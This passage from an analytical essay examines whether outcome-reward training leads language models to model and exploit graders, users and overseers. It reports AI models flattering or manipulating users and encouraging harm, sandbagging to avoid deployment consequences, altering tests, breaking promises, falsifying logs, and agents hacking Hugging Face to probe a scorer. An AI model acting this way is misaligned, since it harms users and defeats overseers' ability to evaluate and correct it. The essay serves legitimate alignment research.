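In another task, users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking or gambling. Those who tried it had a good experience, which could raise their ratings later in the conversation. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, so more users went ahead. It earned reward by changing what users did next, a small instance of the instrumental control incentive from the causal diagrams. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the setup is unrealistic, because trying something harmful always turned out well.

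To study targeting, researchers had a model act as a therapist for users with problems such as drinking, theft or violence. Some users were *gameable*, meaning that the model could win their approval by encouraging the harmful behavior. The rest rewarded sound advice. The model could read notes about each user, which described the gameable ones as gullible or overly dependent on the therapist. Even when only 2 percent of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their harmful behavior while giving almost everyone else appropriate advice. It also responded differently to two prompts that differed only in the user's character traits.

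In the phone-case example, misleading a 2 percent minority raised sales so little that training would take a long time to find that tactic. The way this experiment selects conversations may have made a similar tactic easier to find. If users of both kinds competed for the same places in the top sixteenth, conversations with the gameable 2 percent could fill almost a third of those places, provided they received the highest ratings. Selecting only the best results can give a small group of easily pleased users an influence on training far out of proportion to its size.

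Notes that call a user gullible are a strong hint, so Williams and colleagues tried subtler hints, with half of the users gameable. In one version, the only clue was the user's favorite color, which was red for gameable users and blue for the others. The model learned to target the gameable users even faster than it had with the "gullible" notes, and Williams and colleagues suggest that the word may have made the model more careful. In another version, there were no notes and the opening messages were hard to tell apart. The model struggled when it had to answer at once, but not when the conversation lasted two turns.

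In the hardest version, gameable and other users began with identical messages, so the model could distinguish them only by the rest of the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75 percent of conversations with gameable users and 20 percent of those with other users.

A model can pass the color version of the audience test with little understanding. Liking red doesn't make anyone easier to mislead, and the model needed only a rule that linked red to encouragement. Identical opening messages make the test harder because the model has to gather evidence during the conversation, although a rule about how certain users phrase their replies might still be enough. In a more demanding test, a user who likes red would object to the first piece of bad advice. A model that tracked what the user thought would then stop encouraging them, while one following the color rule would continue.

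Williams and colleagues also asked a trained model to reason in a hidden scratchpad before replying, which it had not done during training. The model almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being, and was often willing to deceive users, supposedly for their own good. It rarely stated harmful motives. Written reasoning like this isn't conclusive evidence of what the model represents internally.

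Targeted behavior is easy to miss in testing. Two standard tests of flattery and one of toxic language often showed no change after training, even when all users had been gameable. When only 2 percent had been gameable, the trained model scored the same as the original. Those tests contain few of the signs that trigger the behavior. Applying the audience test requires knowing which differences between listeners to vary, and the people who ran the training are best placed to know.

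Adding safety examples barely reduced the harmful behavior, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. Using another model to screen out harmful conversations before training often reduced it. In the booking task, however, the trained model stopped lying about the booking and learned to talk users out of booking instead.

Training also made three models from Google's Gemma 2 family more harmful, including one with 27 billion parameters. But all the users were simulated, and most conversations lasted only one or two turns. Williams and colleagues tried conversations of up to ten turns and found training too unstable to produce significantly more harm. Their results therefore support the part of the outcome-reward argument about the people an agent deals with more strongly than the part about long tasks.

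### ChatGPT's flattery update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, after making user approval part of the model's reward. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on April 27 and began returning to the previous version the next day.

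OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed other things, including how the model used its memory of past conversations and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that user ratings probably amplified the shift because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

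User approval also influenced the decision to release the update. In a trial, a small group of users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers thought its behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for flattery. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and launched the update, a decision it later called wrong. Such a trial measures whether users are pleased, so a model that has learned to please them can be expected to do well in it.

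Willison's blog post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* quotes OpenAI's earlier admission that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A user can approve of advice before finding out where it leads, like a customer who hasn't yet had reason to return the phone case. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* announced several steps, including changes to the company's core training techniques to steer the model away from flattery. OpenAI had never wanted this behavior. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at the company, pointed out to Fortune (2025) that its published rules for the model had a section against it.

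This episode is evidence that optimizing for approval can change a real product in ways its developer doesn't intend. It is weaker evidence about the effect of the ratings alone, because OpenAI changed several things at once and describes its explanation as an early assessment. We also can't tell from it whether the model had learned to recognize which users wanted flattery. OpenAI describes a general shift in tone, which would also occur if the model had learned to flatter everyone. Memory made the flattery worse in some cases, which hints that the model was adapting to individual users, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly. One could have tested this by giving the old and new versions the same question with memories of different users, then checking whether the new version's answers varied more from user to user.

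Bargaining would suit the same comparison, because a buyer's offers and questions give clues to what the buyer believes. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) reports strategic deception by language-model agents in simulated bargaining where the agents had only partial information. Its authors, who evaluated and fine-tuned such agents, warn of the same risk when developers train agents to maximize financial returns. To test whether an agent models the buyer, researchers could have it sell the same car to a buyer who believes every claim and to one who asks for the service record. If training for profit made the agent lie more to the first buyer and less to the second, the training would have taught it to track what each buyer will believe.

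## Graders and overseers

An agent that gets better at working out what the grader checks can use that skill throughout training, because some person, program or model sets the reward in every task. Knowing which suppliers deliver late helps an agent run a shop, and knowing what a buyer believes helps it sell a car, but neither helps when the next training task is to fix a bug.

In the earlier budget example, a choice that moved the chance of success by one percentage point took about 40,000 episodes to stand out from the noise. Suppose training mixes a thousand kinds of task in equal shares. A fact that matters this much in only one kind would take about 40 million episodes to learn, since only one episode in a thousand involves it. A skill that added one point in every kind of task would still take only 40,000, provided the same computation inside the network works for all of them. That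 condition is hard to meet, because one task's grader may be a set of unit tests (small programs that run the agent's code and check its output) while another's is a person reading an essay. The network can reuse a habit of looking for clues about the grader, but the clues will differ between tasks.

An agent can think about the grader in every task, but if it follows the instructions, doing so raises its reward only where the instructions leave something open or the grader departs from them. Even an honest agent can gain this way. The model card for *GLM-5.3*, an open-weight language model, describes a coding benchmark whose checks against cheating could reject valid programs because of the software they imported. An agent that knew this could have written an equally honest program that passed.

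Some overseers, such as monitors and supervisors, never set a reward. As with permissions, training favors a model that tracks them only if their actions affect the score.

### Four behaviors that can occur separately

Researchers use several overlapping terms for behavior that involves graders, and it is easy to mistake evidence for one as evidence for another.

*Evaluation awareness* is the ability to recognize that a situation is a test. A model can have this ability without using it. For example, it may correctly identify whether a transcript came from a test or from real use when asked afterwards, even though it did not make that distinction during the task.

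*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) takes the word *metagaming* from tabletop games, where a player metagames by choosing a move based on knowledge from outside the game. The paper uses it for reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the story of the task. A model can metagame without thinking it is in a test, and without the reasoning affecting what it does. For example, a model doing real work for a customer might reason that a monitor could be recording it, and still do what the customer asked.

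*Reward-seeking* requires such an effect. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to a model insofar as it represents its grader, which may be a monitor, and acts on its beliefs about what will earn that grader's approval. If an office agent's instructions mention an approval program that prefers short reports, the agent may write short reports for that reason. The agent isn't metagaming, since the program is part of the task's story, and it hasn't found an unintended way to get approval.

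A model can learn to hack its reward without any idea of a grader. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent learned to circle endlessly and crash into targets for points instead of finishing the race. A coding model could likewise learn to skip difficult tests because doing so earned reward in the past. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) conjectures that something similar explains why some language models find answers to science problems by guessing and checking. If only the final answer counts, guessing and checking is better than giving up, and a correct answer found this way earns the same reward as one the model worked out.

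Of these four behaviors, reward-seeking is the most relevant to premise 4, that training favors models that track whatever raises reward. Metagaming shows that a model represents its overseers, but not that these representations change its actions. A model can earn reward by reward hacking without tracking what raises it.

### Metagaming during o3's training

Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. They examined a period of capabilities-focused reinforcement learning before any safety training, so honesty training can't explain what changed. They ran checkpoints on alignment tests, which give a model some reason to misbehave, and on capability tests made up of hard engineering problems.

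Although this stretch of training included no alignment tests, the share of alignment-test attempts in which the model wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2 to 20.6 percent. The share stayed at zero on the capability tests, so the model wasn't calling every test an alignment test. Metagaming, a broader category, rose on both kinds of test. The model reasoned more about hidden checks and how it might be scored, and it more often searched its surroundings for a grader it assumed was there.

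However, when the researchers asked the model afterwards to tell tests from real use, it didn't do significantly better at the end of this stretch than at the start. Training seems to have changed how often the model brought up what it knew, rather than how well it could recognize a test. This fits the earlier argument that outcome rewards connect existing knowledge to actions more readily than they build new knowledge.

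The researchers told the model that it was in an evaluation and that its score could block its deployment. In one version, scoring above a certain threshold would block deployment, and in the other, scoring below it would. Evaluation awareness, under a wide range of definitions, rose over training only in the version where a high score would block deployment.

Premise 3, that the best action varies with what the agent tracks, suggests why. If only a low score blocks deployment, answering well is best whether the model cares about its score, its deployment or the user's request, so it has little reason to work out what the evaluators want. If a high score blocks deployment, these aims conflict. But a prompt that penalizes good answers is also stranger, and its strangeness alone might lead a model to discuss evaluations.

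The model might also have mentioned graders more often just because it was writing more. Schoen and Nitishinskaya checked this on Log Falsification, a test in which readings exceed a required limit and the model is under pressure to alter the records. Metagaming rose steadily over training while the amount of reasoning stayed roughly constant.

Successful reward hacking remained very rare across the training tasks, so frequent rewards for cheating don't explain the increase. Thinking about hidden tests may help a model even when it writes an honest solution, because it can catch bugs that the tests would find. More reasoning about overseers didn't consistently change behavior. In one test, the model answered a survey in private and then had to give a copy of its answers to a safety board. It reasoned about oversight more as training went on, but its rate of misaligned actions ended close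 to where it began.

Between the last of these checkpoints and the released o3, the model went through further training, including safety training. The results were mixed:

| Test | Metagaming, late checkpoint → release | Misaligned actions, late checkpoint → release |
|---|---|---|
| Log Falsification | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |
| Evaluation where a high score blocks deployment | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |

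On a third test, an impossible programming task, metagaming fell only from 62.1 to 58.3 percent. The large drop on Log Falsification may mean that the model learned to keep honest records for good reasons, or that it still reasoned about its graders but had stopped writing this down. Schoen and Nitishinskaya couldn't yet tell these explanations apart.

Metagaming is rare in real use. Manual review confirmed it in about 0.01 percent of sampled internal conversations with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and in about 0.03 percent of sampled ChatGPT replies. The two figures come from different models and aren't comparable.

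The rise in metagaming in o3 is what one would expect if Cotra was right that training rewards modeling the evaluator. More recent OpenAI training runs have also shown a rise. But the o3 result compares one model before and after training, without a second copy trained on a different reward. The budget experiment by Lamb and colleagues had such copies, so it could show that tracking a budget depended on what the reward measured.

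### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A model's written reasoning doesn't reliably show whether its behavior depends on the grader, so Højmark and colleagues changed what o3 believed about its grader and observed how the model behaved. In this experiment, a belief is information the model can recall and act on.

Stating the grader's preference in the prompt doesn't work well, because a capable model may suspect a trap. In one transcript, GPT-5.5 recognized that a conflict between a grader and a user was a test, and wrote code the way the user preferred. The researchers instead trained models on synthetic documents, such as news articles, company memos and academic papers, that described an invented world as if it were real. They used the same training method as in pretraining, so the model received no reward.

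Suppose the question is whether a model sides with its grader or with its users. The procedure has three steps.

1. Train one copy of the model on documents in which the grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, and users prefer ordinary loops.
2. Train a second copy on documents in which these preferences are reversed.
3. Give both copies the same programming tasks and count how often each uses comprehensions.

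For each party, about 4,600 documents described only what that party wanted. None described an AI system acting on that preference, so the copies had no behavior to imitate.

Let $R$ be the share of programs that use a feature $f$. The grader is $G$, the other party is $D$, and $\neg f$ is the alternative to $f$. The gap is

$$R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

If the first copy uses comprehensions in 70 percent of programs and the second in 30 percent, the gap is 40 percentage points in the grader's favor. If the model gives more weight to its users, the gap is negative. A gap of zero could mean that the model ignores both parties or gives them equal weight.

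The second party is necessary because a model can draw conclusions about one party from another's preferences. In an early version, the researchers trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership. After it learned that European law favored comprehensions, it inferred that the leadership would support the law, so it used comprehensions. A model that only wants to please users might similarly assume that users like whatever graders reward.

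For most comparisons, Højmark and colleagues convert both rates to log-odds before subtracting. If $R_1$ is the first copy's rate and $R_2$ the second copy's, the gap becomes

$$\Delta_f = \ln\frac{R_1}{1-R_1} - \ln\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}$$

This matters when a feature is very common or very rare. A rise from 50 to 54 percent counts as 0.16. A rise from 1 to 5 percent is also four points, but it counts as 1.65 because the odds increase about fivefold.

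To check the method, the researchers trained three copies of GPT-OSS 120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party for all three. On the other three tests, the copy trained to please users sided slightly with the grader on average. The original model already leaned toward the grader, and training reduced that lean without eliminating it. Differences in how convincing the documents are could also tilt a single measurement toward one party. Comparing the gap between parties across two versions of a model therefore gives better evidence than measuring it in either version alone.

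### The rise over o3's training

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints from the stretch of o3's training that Schoen and Nitishinskaya had studied. They tested all six pairwise conflicts among the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. Covering both directions of each conflict with three features of coding style required training 36 copies of each checkpoint. Each copy then took 14 coding tests.

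Averaged over the tests, the gap in the grader's favor grew during training against all three rivals, while the gaps between parties other than the grader changed comparatively little. If later checkpoints had only become better at absorbing documents, or more deferential to authority in general, those gaps should have changed too. The researchers also considered other explanations, such as longer reasoning giving the model more chances to recall the documents, and concluded that none was adequate.

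The rise was clear on the short Python tasks and on a test called Broken Promises, but smaller and less consistent on a test with ethical dilemmas and another with longer programming exercises. Højmark and colleagues don't know why. The last two tests may provoke less reward-seeking, or the model may recall the invented preferences less often in them.

An experiment on honesty also used Broken Promises. The model needs a tool to finish its task, but it can get the necessary rights only by promising a supervisor never to use it. One set of documents taught the model that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other set swapped the two roles. The table shows how often the model made the promise and then broke it.

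| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants finishing | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The gap grew from about 0.7 to about 4.2 in log-odds. On Log Falsification, the gap was also small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one.

The late checkpoint was already breaking its promise at close to the 87 percent rate before it read any of the documents, so reading them didn't make it much more dishonest. Documents in which the grader rewards honesty had a much larger effect. After learning this, the model usually kept its promise, even though the same documents described a leadership that wanted the task finished. A model with a fixed habit of finishing tasks no matter what would have kept breaking its promise.

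Both sets of documents lowered the early checkpoint's rate well below its starting level. Højmark and colleagues suspect that the amount of text about honesty and promises made the model more honest overall. Both copies received documents on both topics, so comparing them partly corrects for this effect.

In these experiments, the model learned a new fact about the grader from documents alone and changed its behavior with no further reward, so it wasn't just following a fixed rule about a particular cue. But it could be following a more general rule, "do what the grader rewards," which doesn't require predicting how the grader will react to each action. A more demanding test could teach the model that the grader reads only the last file the model writes. If the model then used the grader's preferred style only in that file, it would be predicting where its choices affect the score.

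The coding results also have a less worrying interpretation. In programming, tests often define what counts as a correct solution, so a model might learn to treat the grader as the best guide to what the task requires. This explains the promises less well. In one example, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership considered any broken commitment a failure, called its own plan deceptive, and went ahead because it expected the grader to reward finishing. Højmark and colleagues say they picked such examples by hand, so the examples show that this reasoning occurs but not how often.

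Reward-seeking of this kind makes safety training harder to assess, because a model that learns what graders punish can score perfectly in training without changing what it would do when nobody grades it. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that teaching o3 to reason about rules against deception reduced hidden misconduct in tests from 13 to 0.4 percent, but warns that a model's growing ability to recognize tests may confound the result. Højmark and colleagues report that this training carried over to new situations significantly less well when the model was more aware of its graders.

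### Models that had learned to cheat

If the method measures reward-seeking, it should read higher for models that have learned sophisticated forms of cheating. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, had trained two such models, based on GPT-OSS 120b and Kimi K2.5. Redwood rewarded them for code that passed the tests, without supervising how they did it, and both learned to alter the tests.

Højmark and colleagues compared each with its original on short Python tasks. For list comprehensions, the average gap in the grader's favor rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in GPT-OSS 120b and from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5. Redwood already had the impression that the GPT-OSS model had taken on reward-seeking more strongly. The exploits the models had learned never appeared in the documents, so the change seems not to be limited to them.

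This experiment doesn't separate the effect of learning to cheat from that of outcome-based training in general. Separating them would require a third copy trained for equally long on the same tasks, with tests it couldn't alter. The o3 results suggest that cheating isn't essential, since the grader's influence grew during a period of training when successful hacks were very rare. GPT-OSS 120b also had a gap of 33 points before Redwood's training.

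These experiments provide some of the best evidence that training can favor tracking a grader. They are weaker evidence about long tasks, because most of the tests were short, simple programming problems. The evidence for a rise during ordinary capability training comes from a single run of one model, and each reported rate comes from a single trained copy. In a check on a smaller model, the results of five repeats stayed within 4 to 6 points of one another. However, any two repeats shared more than 80 percent of their documents, so independent repeats would probably vary more.

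### Signs of the grader inside the network

Anthropic's system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models, provide evidence from the models' internal activity. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic used a monitor to read this activity in Claude Opus 4.8 during reinforcement learning. In around 5 percent of sampled episodes, the monitor detected signs of grader awareness even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model didn't write about it. Anthropic also saw early versions of the model speculate in writing about what a grader probably checks and adjust their answers to match.

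Such a monitor detects that a concept is active but doesn't show that the concept affects the model's actions. With Claude Fable 5, Anthropic also tested whether changing a representation affected behavior. Using linear probes like those in the Sokoban study, Anthropic found that the model represented environments differently depending on how easy they were to exploit, and that this difference grew over training. When Anthropic altered the model's internal activity to weaken its representation of the grader, the model's behavior changed and its training reward fell.

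That last result bears directly on premise 4, because if weakening a representation lowers the reward, the representation was probably helping the model earn it. But in the Sokoban experiments, random changes to the network also altered its behavior in some puzzles, so the result should be read with caution. It would be convincing if weakening the grader representation reduced the reward clearly more than random changes of the same size did.

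### Agents that studied their scorer

OpenAI agents directed a much longer effort at a grader in July 2026, when they hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a cybersecurity evaluation called ExploitGym. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI studying the incident. One of the METR investigators, Ajeya Cotra, had described the training game four years earlier.

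According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and about 700 took part in the attack. The investigators concluded that the agents mainly wanted to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. Greenblatt (2026) writes that the agents found a general way to cheat within four hours, then spent several days trying to get the scorer to accept the results.

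These agents clearly represented their scorer, and this shaped what they did for days. Højmark and colleagues' experiments can't show behavior on that scale. But we can't tell from the incident what caused the behavior. The agents were in an evaluation with a score to earn, so an agent that took "succeed at this evaluation" as its instructions might also have become interested in the scorer. To separate this explanation from the effect of earlier rewards, researchers would need to run checkpoints from before and after outcome-based training in the same evaluation, under secure conditions.

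*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews two earlier studies of reward hacking, from 2024 and 2025, and rates the concern that models will target the scoring process itself as weakly plausible. In the 2024 study, by Denison and colleagues, models that had learned simpler forms of cheating tampered with their own reward less than 1 percent of the time. Further training didn't eliminate this behavior, but the researchers had trained the models on a specially designed sequence of tasks that might not occur in practice.

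### Reward as a cause and reward as a goal

Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* challenges the idea that training on reward produces a system that pursues reward. Højmark and colleagues cite it for the point that a model can keep earning high reward without representing reward at all. This is possible because, in the policy gradient formula, the score $R$ determines how the weights change after an episode but isn't an input to the policy, so the boat that circled for points didn't need a concept of points to learn that behavior.

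This is a good objection to inferring reward-seeking from the training algorithm alone. It is weaker against premise 4, that training favors using a representation of the grader when doing so earns more reward. A network that has read about graders may already have that representation. Højmark and colleagues' definition excludes models that collect reward without representing a grader, and their experiment changed only what the model had read about the preferences of graders and other parties. In o3, training seems to have increased the influence of this representation. Turner's point still applies when the only relevant evidence about a model is a high score.

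Transcripts are also hard to interpret. Schoen and Nitishinskaya often struggled to tell whether o3 thought it was in an alignment test, or even in training. The model sometimes used "evaluation" and "training environment" interchangeably, and over time it increasingly used words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" to refer to overseers outside the story of the task. It also used the name Redwood for many things connected with deception or evaluation. Counting metagaming therefore requires many judgments about what the model meant.

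In one set of experiments, Schoen and Nitishinskaya tried to shift o3's internal activity toward "test" or toward "real use". On some tests, shifts in either direction removed the misaligned behavior. They take this as evidence that the difference between tests and real use isn't the concept that most affects this model's behavior.

Written reasoning can also leave out influences on a model's actions. In tests that Højmark and colleagues designed to provoke reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints wrote about graders in 30 to 32 percent of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 percent. The Hugging Face case has another problem, because noze reports that 7 percent of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed.

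The belief experiment avoids most of these problems by counting loops and broken promises instead of interpreting reasoning. Like the transcripts, it also suggests that graders became more important to o3 during this stretch of training, so it is less likely that the finding comes from misreading the transcripts. However, the two studies share authors and a model, so a replication by another group on a different training run would strengthen the evidence a lot.

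A model might seek approval as an end in itself, or to protect something else, such as its current weights or its future influence. Even a perfect measure of reward-seeking wouldn't distinguish these motives. Højmark and colleagues' definition covers both because the behavior looks the same while a grader is present. Researchers could try to separate them by teaching one copy of a model that a grader's scores will change its weights, and another that the scores are thrown away. The second copy should stop following the grader if the model seeks approval only to avoid modification. It should continue if the model values approval for itself, or if following the grader is a strong enough habit.

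The evaluation in which a high score blocks deployment provides a little evidence here. A model that cared only about its score would answer as well as it could. The released o3 deliberately underperformed in 10.8 percent of attempts, and Schoen and Nitishinskaya think the consequences for its deployment or capabilities were at least part of the reason. Underperforming for that reason is closer to Carlsmith's strategic awareness than choosing a coding style is, because it involves what the overseers will do with the result. But the model could read those consequences in the prompt, so it didn't have to work them out. The rate was also only 1.7 percent at the end of capability training, so most of the increase came later.

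Apollo Research's *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (2026) concerns reasoning that connects a model's actions in an episode with what it will do after training. A model would need this reasoning if it sought approval in order to control how training changes it. A model can consider the connection without acting on it, just as it can reason about a monitor and then do what it would have done anyway.

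## Strategic knowledge from pretraining compared with strategy learned from outcomes

When o3 reasoned about its graders, it used ideas that people had written about long before its reinforcement learning began. Pretraining text includes grant applications, office memoirs, advice on passing a kitchen inspection, and papers on how companies train and test AI systems. If an email breaks off after "I'm asking for a larger budget because", a model that represents what managers like to hear will predict the rest better than one that doesn't. An agent's strategic behavior may therefore come from pretraining, even if it first appears after long training on outcomes.

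Pretraining moves the weights in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{text}}\left[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right]$$

where $x_t$ is the next token in a document and $x_{<t}$ is everything before it. The policy gradient contains nearly the same expression, but there the model produced the actions itself, and each action counts in proportion to the episode's score minus the baseline. In pretraining, the document's author produced the tokens, and every token counts equally. An email that won the budget and an email that lost it both train the model, to the same degree.

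Pretraining lets a model learn about plans it would never try. An outcome reward can't reinforce a plan that no attempt has completed, but a single case study that describes the plan trains the model on every move in it. The model learns only to predict the case study, though, and may never act on what it has learned.

### What GPT-3 knew

Carlsmith and Cotra both discuss this gap using GPT-3, a text predictor that OpenAI released in 2020. Carlsmith would not call such a system strategically aware, even if its models of the world were good enough, unless it used them to generate plans. He leaves open whether GPT-3 does something like planning as it writes, since its output might not show it. He also thinks that training a sophisticated enough system to predict text could produce internal planning that its designers didn't expect.

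Cotra doubts that GPT-3 had much of this knowledge. It had information that language models and a company called OpenAI existed, and with the right prompt it would call itself a language model trained by OpenAI. But she considers this knowledge superficial and inconsistent, because GPT-3 could not reliably predict text describing its own architecture, data and training. She ranks its situational awareness above that of computer-controlled video game characters and below that of a laboratory mouse.

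GPT-3 failed partly because people wrote its training text before OpenAI published a description of the model, so the text lacked some of the information GPT-3 failed to predict. Current models are trained on a lot of text about their predecessors, but they still have to infer that a sentence about "language models" applies to them and is relevant to their current task.

### The two sources side by side

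| | Pretraining on text | Training on outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| What the signal rewards | Predicting the next token | Getting the result |
| Whose position it concerns | Anyone's, including fictional characters and other AI systems | The agent's own, in its training tasks |
| Which errors it corrects | Wrong predictions of what people write | Actions that lead to a lower score |
| Can the model learn unwritten facts about a particular grader? | Only by guessing from similar graders | Yes, if they affect the score often enough |
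| What would remove the result | Filtering the documents | Changing the reward |

Suppose a reviewer never reads past the second page, and nobody has written this down. A pretrained model can guess that busy reviewers skim, but to find out where this reviewer stops, it needs her scores or some of her past reviews to read during the task. A model trained on outcome rewards can learn where she stops without anyone stating it, though only slowly if this seldom changes the score.

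Pretraining and outcome training also leave different mistakes in place. A model that predicts business memoirs well has learned how people say they won over their superiors. If the memoirs omit the role of luck, the model will predict them better by omitting it too. Outcome training corrects this error if acting on it loses reward, but has no effect on a false belief that never reduces reward.

The last row of the table is a simplification. Changing the reward can stop an agent from acting on what it knows about graders, but probably won't remove that knowledge. Filtering the training data can fail to keep the knowledge out, because a model can infer facts from documents that don't mention them. Carlsmith points out that a sophisticated system might infer strategically important information from a source that people thought was harmless, and that training on large amounts of internet text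 seems a poor way to limit what a system understands about its situation.

### Three hypotheses

Outcome training could produce a more strategic agent in at least three ways.

- *Building.* It creates representations that the network didn't have, such as a model of what a particular grader overlooks.
- *Strengthening.* The network already represents these things. Training draws the representations out, sharpens them, and makes actions depend on them more.
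- *Frequency.* The representations and their effects on behavior stay the same, and training only makes the model use them in more of its episodes.

The frequency and strengthening hypotheses can predict the same change in behavior. Suppose a grader likes short reports, and a model writes them half the time when it isn't thinking about the grader. Its overall rate of short reports rises from 54 percent before training to 74 percent afterwards. Under the frequency hypothesis, the model might consider the grader in 10 percent of episodes before training and 60 percent afterwards, writing short reports in 90 percent of those episodes both times. Under the strengthening hypothesis, it might consider the grader in 60 percent of episodes throughout, while its rate of short reports in those episodes rises from 57 to 90 percent.

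An experimenter can distinguish the two explanations by telling the untrained model to consider the grader every time. The model should write short reports 90 percent of the time if training changes only how often it considers the grader, but 57 percent of the time if training strengthens the effect of considering the grader.

The hypotheses also make different predictions about four kinds of system. The base model is the model before outcome training, and the late checkpoint is from near the end of that training.

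| System | Building | Strengthening | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Lacks the knowledge, even with reminders and many attempts | Has the knowledge, but acts on it only weakly when reminded | Acts like the late checkpoint when reminded |
| Late checkpoint | Knows or can do things the base model can't | Acts more strongly on what the base model already knew | Acts on the same knowledge more often |
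| Model pretrained on filtered text | Can learn from reward what the filter removed, given enough episodes | Gains only where the filter left traces | Gains almost nothing, because the traces stay faint |
| Agent trained without text | Can learn to track resources and overseers | Has nothing to strengthen | Has nothing to use more often |

The prediction about agents without text is the easiest to check, since the Sokoban network learned to represent and use plans from reward alone. Training on reward can therefore build planning ability without pretraining on text. It is less clear how much of this happens in a language model, which starts with a lot of relevant knowledge and gets far less practice at any one task.

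### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Researchers have argued about almost the same question in mathematics and programming. They mostly use *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. A model that solves a problem 2 percent of the time will usually fail on a single attempt, but it has a 92 percent chance of solving it at least once in 128. If reinforcement learning only makes rare successes more common, the pretrained model should catch up with the reinforcement-trained one when both get enough attempts.

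In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models with versions trained on automatically checked answers in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained versions solved more problems with one attempt at each, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percent more problems than its trained version at 128 attempts.

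For example, suppose training raises the success rate on problem A from 30 to 90 percent and lowers it on problem B from 2 percent to zero. Average single-attempt success across the two problems rises from 16 to 45 percent, while average pass@128 falls from about 96 to 50 percent. In one of Yue and colleagues' own training runs, single-attempt success on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent while pass@256 steadily fell.

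Lucky guesses don't seem to account for the base models' success. Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to 25 school mathematics problems that it rarely got right, and found at least one sound line of reasoning for 24 of them. They also found that the base model assigned fairly high probability to the reward-trained model's solutions, though they checked this on only two problems. By contrast, a small model trained on a stronger model's solutions beat its base model at every number of attempts, because those solutions introduced ways of reasoning that training on reward had not.

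*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of training a 14-billion-parameter model, states flatly that reinforcement learning doesn't expand what a model can do. Success on one attempt rose by 2.1 percentage points, and pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633. Those two pass@64 scores match 20 and 19 problems solved out of 30, so the whole decline could come from a single problem.

Yue and colleagues left open whether agents that interact with an environment over many turns would be different. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, tested this with a search tool. They used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model on 200 questions, rewarding only correct answers. Then they gave the trained and untrained models 64 attempts at each of 300 new questions, with up to five rounds of searching per attempt. Some questions needed two separate searches,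 while others, such as one about the nationality of a film's director, needed the result of one search to write the next. The table shows the percentage of questions each model solved at least once.

| Task | Untrained | Trained | Newly solved | No longer solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, without search | 84 | 84 | 3 | 3 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 86 | 5 | 1 |
| Second search depends on the first | 77 | 81 | 5 | 1 |

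Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning expands an agent's abilities, specifically on tasks with dependent searches. The counts give only modest support to this. If each of the six dependent-search problems that changed had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about 22 percent of the time. Pooling both kinds of search question gives ten gained and two lost, which would occur by chance only about 4 percent of the time. But the table shows the same gain on both kinds, so the gain isn't specific to dependent searches. Failing 64 times also doesn't prove that a model can't solve a problem, since a model with a 1 percent success rate would fail all 64 attempts about 53 percent of the time.

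Their comparison with imitation is better evidence for dependence. A copy of the model trained on expert searches for the same 200 questions solved only 73 of the dependent-search problems, fewer than the untrained model. So demonstrations don't always widen a model's abilities, though they did for the small model in Yue and colleagues' experiment.

Zhai and colleagues also examined how the agent improved, and found that training made it favor strategies the untrained model already used, especially for combining the information it gathered. This is closer to strengthening existing strategies than to building new ones, although they describe the result as teaching new capabilities.

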